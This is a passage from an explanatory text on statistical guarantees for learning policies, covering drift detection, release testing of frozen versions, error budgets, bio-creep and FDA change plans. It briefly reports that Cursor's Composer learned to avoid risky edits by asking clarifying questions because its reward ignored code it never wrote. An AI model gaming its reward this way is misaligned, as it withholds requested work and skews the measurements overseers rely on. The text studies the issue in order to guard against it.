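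Their detector reaches these rates without being given either distribution. It divides the data into short blocks, learns from the p-values of one block which values have become common, and bets on those values in the next. It has to learn from past p-values only, because a score that gave 0 to every cost already in the log and 1 to any other would make each new job look extreme.

The results on detection speed assume independent observations and a single abrupt change, but a learning policy may change every night. Restarting requires only fair bets, so an engineer can also use it with weighted p-values, though the proof of optimal speed doesn't cover that case.

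The simulations also tested only a simpler version with a fixed score, where the restarted detector was up to about 350 times as fast as a single martingale. The exact factor depends on how long each run lasted, because the single martingale often hadn't raised an alarm by the end.

### What to do when the alarm sounds

Hennhöfer and colleagues deliberately leave the response to an alarm out of their software, because evidence of a change doesn't show whether to retrain, recalibrate or do something else. The robot's owner should stop relying on the bound at once. Until there is a new bound, the owner can budget for 100 dollars per job, the value of the most expensive load. The engineer should also pause the nightly retraining, because the cause is harder to find while the policy keeps changing.

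The repair depends on why the calibration failed. If the propensities in the log are wrong, for instance because they leave out a safety filter's vetoes, correcting them may be enough. If a new kind of crate has arrived, the engineer needs episodes with that crate. If the packers use less padding, the engineer needs new episodes for every policy, including the fallback. Retraining alone doesn't repair the bound, because the new policy also needs a valid calibration set.

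The new calibration set should contain only jobs that ran after the alarm. The jobs just before it include the expensive ones that triggered it, so a bound based on them would tend to be too high, and earlier jobs may predate the change. The engineer then starts a new martingale. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 1%, the engineer can divide that 1% among successive martingales, as with successive policy versions.

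### Why silence isn't proof

The absence of an alarm is weak evidence against slow drift, such as the 2% nightly rise that takes the mean cost from 10 to 14 dollars. If the engineer recalibrates every morning on the previous day's jobs, even the best possible bet needs about 23,000 jobs to detect a 2% difference, so the monitor would almost certainly miss the whole rise. The engineer should therefore also keep one old calibration set unchanged and compare every new job with it, using weights to account for the updates since then.

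Adaptation can similarly hide a problem. If adaptive conformal inference raises the damage bound from 23 to 46 dollars after a bad update, the miss rate returns to 10%, so a monitor that counts misses raises no alarm. WATCH can also fail to raise an alarm during a shift that is harmful at first, if the classifier learns the correct weights before the wealth reaches the alarm threshold. The owner should track the size of the bound and the average cost alongside the alarm.

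The gambler also detects only changes that the bets can profit from. Suppose an update makes both cheap and expensive jobs more common, so that 20% of p-values fall below 0.1, 20% fall above 0.9 and the rest are spread evenly in between. The bound now fails twice as often as it should, but the average p-value is still 0.5, so neither 1.5 − p nor 0.5 + p gains on average. A second gambler who bets directly on misses would detect this change.

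Some early changes can escape any detector. If costs change after 50 jobs and then stay the same, the data from job 51 onwards look like those of a robot that always behaved that way, and a valid detector must rarely alarm for such a robot. The first 50 jobs are the only evidence of the earlier behaviour, and further monitoring can't add to it. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, for any fixed change point, there are changes that a detector catches with a probability practically no higher than its false-alarm rate, however long it runs.

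## Frozen policy versions or continuous updates

The most direct way to get a bound for a learning policy is to freeze one version and calibrate a bound for that version alone. Training can continue in the background, but the robot doesn't act on what is learned until the engineer releases the next version. Freezing also makes a monitor's alarms easier to interpret, because an update can't be the cause if the policy hasn't changed since its last calibration.

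### Releasing one version

1. Freeze the policy and everything that affects its choices, including the damage model, the safety filter and any memory the policy writes to. A robot with fixed weights that looks up its own past jobs before it chooses a grip is still learning.
2. Give the new version a small share of the jobs, say 10%, and leave the rest to the current version, which is also the fallback. A random draw should decide which jobs the new version gets. If the staff give it the easy loads, its bound will be too low.
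3. Record the cost of every trial job. If a person had to step in, enter the full 100 dollars. Leaving such jobs out would repeat the mistake with Composer's invalid tool calls.
4. Compute the split conformal bound from these costs.
5. If the version passes a test that the owner set before the trial, give it all the jobs.
6. Start a new test martingale for it, and watch the size of its bound.
7. Retire the version when a better one has passed or an alarm sounds. Keep it runnable, because later reweighting and comparisons may need it.

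The fifth step can invalidate the fourth. Suppose the true 90% point of the costs is 23 dollars, and the owner releases the version only if its bound from 99 trial jobs is below 23. The bounds that pass came out low by luck, and costs exceed them in nearly 13% of jobs instead of 10%. If the bound affects the release decision at all, the engineer should compute a new one from the first 99 jobs after the release.

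### Why fresh episodes are enough

Once the version is frozen, each job's load arrives from the same mix, the policy draws a grip with the same probabilities, and the warehouse responds as before. If one job also has no effect on the next, the trial costs and the next cost are independent draws from one distribution, so they are exchangeable and the argument with the cards applies again. It doesn't matter how the training script used the older data, because it produced this version before any of the trial costs existed.

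This restores exchangeability only if the environment doesn't change, and a trial may not show how people will react to the new version. Packers who see it on one job in ten may not change their habits until it handles every job, which is another reason to recalibrate after the full release.

### How many episodes a release takes

A 99% bound from 99 episodes has rank ⌈0.99 × 100⌉ = 99, so it is the largest cost in the trial. With 98 episodes the rank is still 99, which is more than the number of episodes, so the bound is infinite. Ninety-nine episodes are therefore the minimum for a finite bound, but the 99% coverage holds only on average over calibration sets. About 37% of calibration sets of that size give a bound whose true coverage is below 99%.

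The owner may instead want evidence that some failure, such as a dropped load, happens in fewer than 1% of jobs. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of 299 jobs in a row without a failure is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. So 299 failure-free jobs show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. By the same calculation, the largest of 299 costs is a 99% bound for at least 95% of calibration sets.

A failure-free trial is a harsh test for a good version. A test that allows a failure or two takes longer but rejects fewer good versions:

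| Failures allowed | Jobs needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The engineer has to choose the row before the trial. If they plan for 299 jobs and move down a row after each failure, a version with a true failure rate of 1% passes about 9% of the time instead of 5%. A confidence sequence would allow a flexible trial length, but the trial would be somewhat longer.

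A trial can always stop early once the version has failed it, so bad versions use few jobs. If the trial allows no failures, a version that fails in 5% of jobs ends it after 20 jobs on average.

Good versions take much longer. A robot with 100 jobs a week and a 10% trial share needs 10 weeks to collect 99 trial jobs and 30 weeks to collect 299. A fleet of 96 such robots collects 299 in a little over two days. The owner of a single robot has to accept a larger trial share, a looser bound or only a few releases a year.

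### An error budget for many versions

Each test can pass a bad version by luck. If twenty bad versions each have a 5% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The chance is lower if some of the twenty versions are good, since passing a good version isn't an error. But a script that trains for speed may well propose many bad versions.

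The remedy is to treat the permitted error as a budget. The table shows how many failure-free jobs a version needs under three ways of spending 5%:

| Error allowed per test | Jobs for version 1 | Jobs for version 20 | What stays below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 299 | 299 | The error of each test on its own |
| 0.25% | 597 | 597 | The chance of a wrong release in any 20 consecutive tests |
| 5% / (j × (j + 1)) for test number j | 368 | 900 | The chance of any wrong release, ever |

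Rejected versions also count as tests, because each could have passed by luck. The required number of jobs grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, so protecting twenty releases takes twice as much data as protecting one.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) uses a moving window like the one in the middle row. A device maker spends part of the budget on each proposed change and gets it back when the test leaves the window. With an infinitely long window, the budget never comes back, and the tests eventually become too strict to pass anything. A looser version of the rule also replenishes the budget whenever a new version proves strictly better than the current "benchmark", which is the last version that did so. Ordinary approvals don't replenish it, since a company could otherwise gain budget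 by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable as a replacement for the other.

### Getting worse in small steps

An error budget limits wrong decisions, but performance can also decline through a series of correct ones. Release tests often allow a new version to be slightly worse in one respect if it is better in another, and these small losses add up if the engineer compares each version only with the previous one. The same problem is called bio-creep in drug trials, where researchers test new treatments against the latest accepted one.

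Feng and colleagues simulated repeated updates to a diagnostic classifier, measuring the share of sick patients it detects and the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version was acceptable if it was at most 5 percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one. Each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two. Every update was acceptable, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so the rule that compared proposals only with the latest approved version let both measures decline steadily.

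Comparing every proposal with the first version avoids this but allows a different loss. In a second simulation, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. By then, the first version was so easy to match that this rule performed much like approving every proposal.

Feng and colleagues therefore require a new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved before it. The engineer tests against the oldest version first and stops at the first failure. Because the order is fixed, each comparison can use the full error level. In the first simulation, this rule rejects the second update because it is worse than the original on both measures. In the second simulation, however, comparing only with the latest version gave the best average performance, because that rule tested at a less strict level and approved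 improvements sooner.

The same choice arises in the warehouse. Suppose updates lower the robot's drop rate from 5% to 2% and then raise it again by 1 point at a time, with more loads per hour each time. With a margin of 1 point and enough data to measure the rates exactly, the three rules stop at different places:

| The engineer compares the new version with | Highest drop rate approved |
|---|---|
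| The latest version | No limit |
| The first version (5%) | 6% |
| Every earlier version (best 2%) | 3% |

Valid calibration doesn't prevent a policy from getting worse over successive versions. Each version can have a correct 90% bound while the bounds rise from $23 to $24, $25 and beyond. The owner also needs a fixed ceiling on the bound or a fixed reference version to compare against.

These comparisons take far more data than the failure-free test. To show that a version with a 2% drop rate is at most 1 point worse than another, with a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of success, the engineer needs about 2,400 jobs under each. Feng and colleagues could run all their classifiers on the same patients, which reduces the data needed. A robot can do each job under only one policy, so the engineer has to run the old versions again or reweight their logs. Feng and colleagues' guarantees also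 assume a constant patient population, and they recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before relying on the guarantees.

### Certifying a version before it runs

The trial exposes real loads to an unproven policy. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh tried to avoid that in 2015 with high-confidence policy improvement. The owner sets a minimum average reward and a confidence level. The algorithm uses one part of the old log to find a promising policy and the rest to compute a lower confidence bound on its reward. If that bound is above the minimum, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns nothing.

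That bound holds only at a sample size fixed in advance. Karampatziakis and colleagues removed the restriction with what they call gated deployment. The candidate waits in a staging area while the current policy does all the work. After each job, the engineer updates a confidence sequence for the average of

weight × reward − reward

which equals the candidate's expected reward minus the current policy's. The engineer deploys the candidate when the whole interval is above zero and discards it when the whole interval is below zero.

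In their test on images of handwritten digits, the candidate's accuracy was about 17 percentage points higher than the current policy's. At 99% confidence, the gate opened after 657 samples. An ordinary A/B test, which runs both policies side by side, needed 440. The gate was slower, but the candidate made no real decisions before it opened, whereas the A/B test would have run the candidate 220 times even if the candidate had been the worse policy.

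Because the gate requires proof of an improvement, not just of a tolerable loss, performance can decline across releases only through false approvals, as long as the environment stays the same. But that risk accumulates over repeated tests. If twenty worse candidates each have a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is up to 18%.

If the current policy is still learning, the engineer can instead use the confidence sequences of Waudby-Smith and colleagues. These compare a candidate with the average of all the policies that ran, so a candidate that beats the average can still be worse than last night's version.

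Because a gate relies on reweighting, it also can't assess actions that the current policy never tries or predict how the packers will react. A higher average reward doesn't imply a valid damage bound either. A gate therefore works best as a filter before the trial, so that fewer bad versions reach real loads.

### Medical devices and a code editor

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) historically approved only "locked" algorithms, which don't change after approval. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), allows a maker to get planned changes authorized in advance. The maker's plan should describe the changes, their likely impact, and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker then doesn't need a new submission for each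 change the plan covers.

FDA's 2024 edition of the same guidance covers software that updates itself automatically, but the maker still has to set the acceptance criteria beforehand. The test data must be independent of the training data and should generally come from several other sites. Failing the criteria counts as a deviation from the plan. If the maker goes ahead with a significant change anyway, it will probably need a new submission, and selling the device in the meantime can be illegal. The guidance is only a recommendation, but in practice a continuously learning device that follows it is updated through a series of tested releases.

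A statutory rule helps prevent gradual decline. Many makers get FDA clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, they must compare theirs with the version FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. However, once FDA clears a modified device through a later submission, that device can serve as the comparison for others, so performance could still drift over a long enough chain of clearances.

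Cursor works on a very different timescale. According to Jackson and colleagues, each update cycle for Composer takes five hours. In each cycle, the team collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns them into rewards and updates the weights. It then runs the new version on evaluations, including CursorBench, and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. The company reports that in A/B tests, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

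A policy updated every five hours is a series of short-lived frozen versions, about 1,750 a year, so the calculation for separate releases applies. If all of them were bad and each had a 5% chance of passing, about 88 would pass. To keep the chance of passing even one bad version in the year below 5%, each version would need about 1,040 failure-free episodes instead of 299. That is a negligible amount of data for a product with millions of users.

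The delay before an outcome is known is a tighter limit. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours before anyone checks the result. A version could then be replaced before its outcomes are known. Thousands of episodes from a few heavy users also give less information than the same number of independent episodes.

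Checking for regressions against the previous version also allows bio-creep. Composer once learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalize code it never wrote. The share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply if the team hadn't noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. A release test that counted only bad edits would have passed every version in that decline, since a model that edits less also makes fewer bad edits. A warehouse robot could similarly leave every difficult crate to a person, so the owner should test how much work a version does as well as how much it breaks.

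Jain gives an example of how much a single retraining can change a policy. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28% more often. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before, but the old log contained many that the new model wouldn't have made.

### The two regimes side by side

| | Frozen versions | Continuous updates |
|---|---|---|
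| Guarantee available | Per-episode coverage for each version while the environment holds still | Long-run coverage without assumptions; per-episode coverage only with exact weights or a known limit on each update |
| Data needed | New episodes for every version: at least 99 for a finite 99% bound, and 299 or more for a release test | No separate trial, but every outcome, and recorded propensities for any reweighting |
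| Speed of learning | One improvement per trial | One improvement per night, or per episode |
| Typical failure | The environment changes under an old bound, or quality declines over many approvals | A run of misses after a bad update, or bounds too wide to use |

The amount of data per version often determines which to choose. A robot that does 100 jobs a week and retrains every night has about 14 jobs per version, which is enough for a finite 90% bound but not for a 99% one. With one release a month, it could spend a week calibrating a 90% bound and use it for the other three weeks.

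Freezing the policy is better when a single miss has serious consequences and outcomes arrive quickly compared with the rate at which the warehouse changes. If the catalogue of goods changes every two weeks and a trial takes ten weeks, the bound is out of date before the release. Continuous updates with an adaptive threshold then make more sense, if the owner can tolerate a run of misses. They also suit products like code suggestions, where a miss only distracts the user for a moment.

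### Mixed designs

The owner can combine the two regimes. In the simplest mixture, a frozen version handles all the jobs, the script trains on its log every night, and the gate determines when a candidate goes on trial. This loses little if the frozen version explores enough, but it fails if the candidate needs to try actions that the frozen version never takes.

Another option is to freeze the policy only within each round and carry the guarantee over to the next version with an allowance for the update, as for the car in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. The new plan has a guarantee from its first run, so it needs no trial. But if each round has a 5% chance of an unlucky calibration, those chances can add up to 100% over twenty rounds. Allowing only 0.25% per round keeps the total at 5%. With 1,000 runs per round, the radius then has to be the 955th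 smallest distance instead of the 939th, which is a modest change. The design is attractive when the engineer knows the sensitivity constant, since guessing it would make the design unsafe.

If the script caps how far it can move the policy each night, the robot can also learn for a few nights between calibrations. With the cap of 2 percentage points a night, a 90% bound lasts for at most four updates before the engineer has to freeze the policy for another 99 jobs. This makes sense for a fleet that collects 99 jobs in a few hours, but a single robot would spend longer paused for calibration than learning.

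The owner of a large fleet can also keep one old version running on a random 5% of the jobs, however often the rest of the fleet updates. If costs rise for both the old version and the current one, the warehouse has probably changed. If they rise only for the current one, the updates are probably the cause. Comparing the current version with the old one also shows how much quality has changed since the old one's release, which a comparison with last night's version can't. The drawback is that the jobs given to the old version don't benefit from anything the fleet has learned since then.

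Finally, the owner can divide the work by how serious a failure would be. A frozen version with a calibrated bound handles the glass, and a learning policy with an adaptive threshold handles the towels. The division has to depend only on the load. If the learning policy could pass difficult towel jobs to the frozen version, each nightly update would change the mix of jobs the frozen version receives, and its bound would no longer hold.
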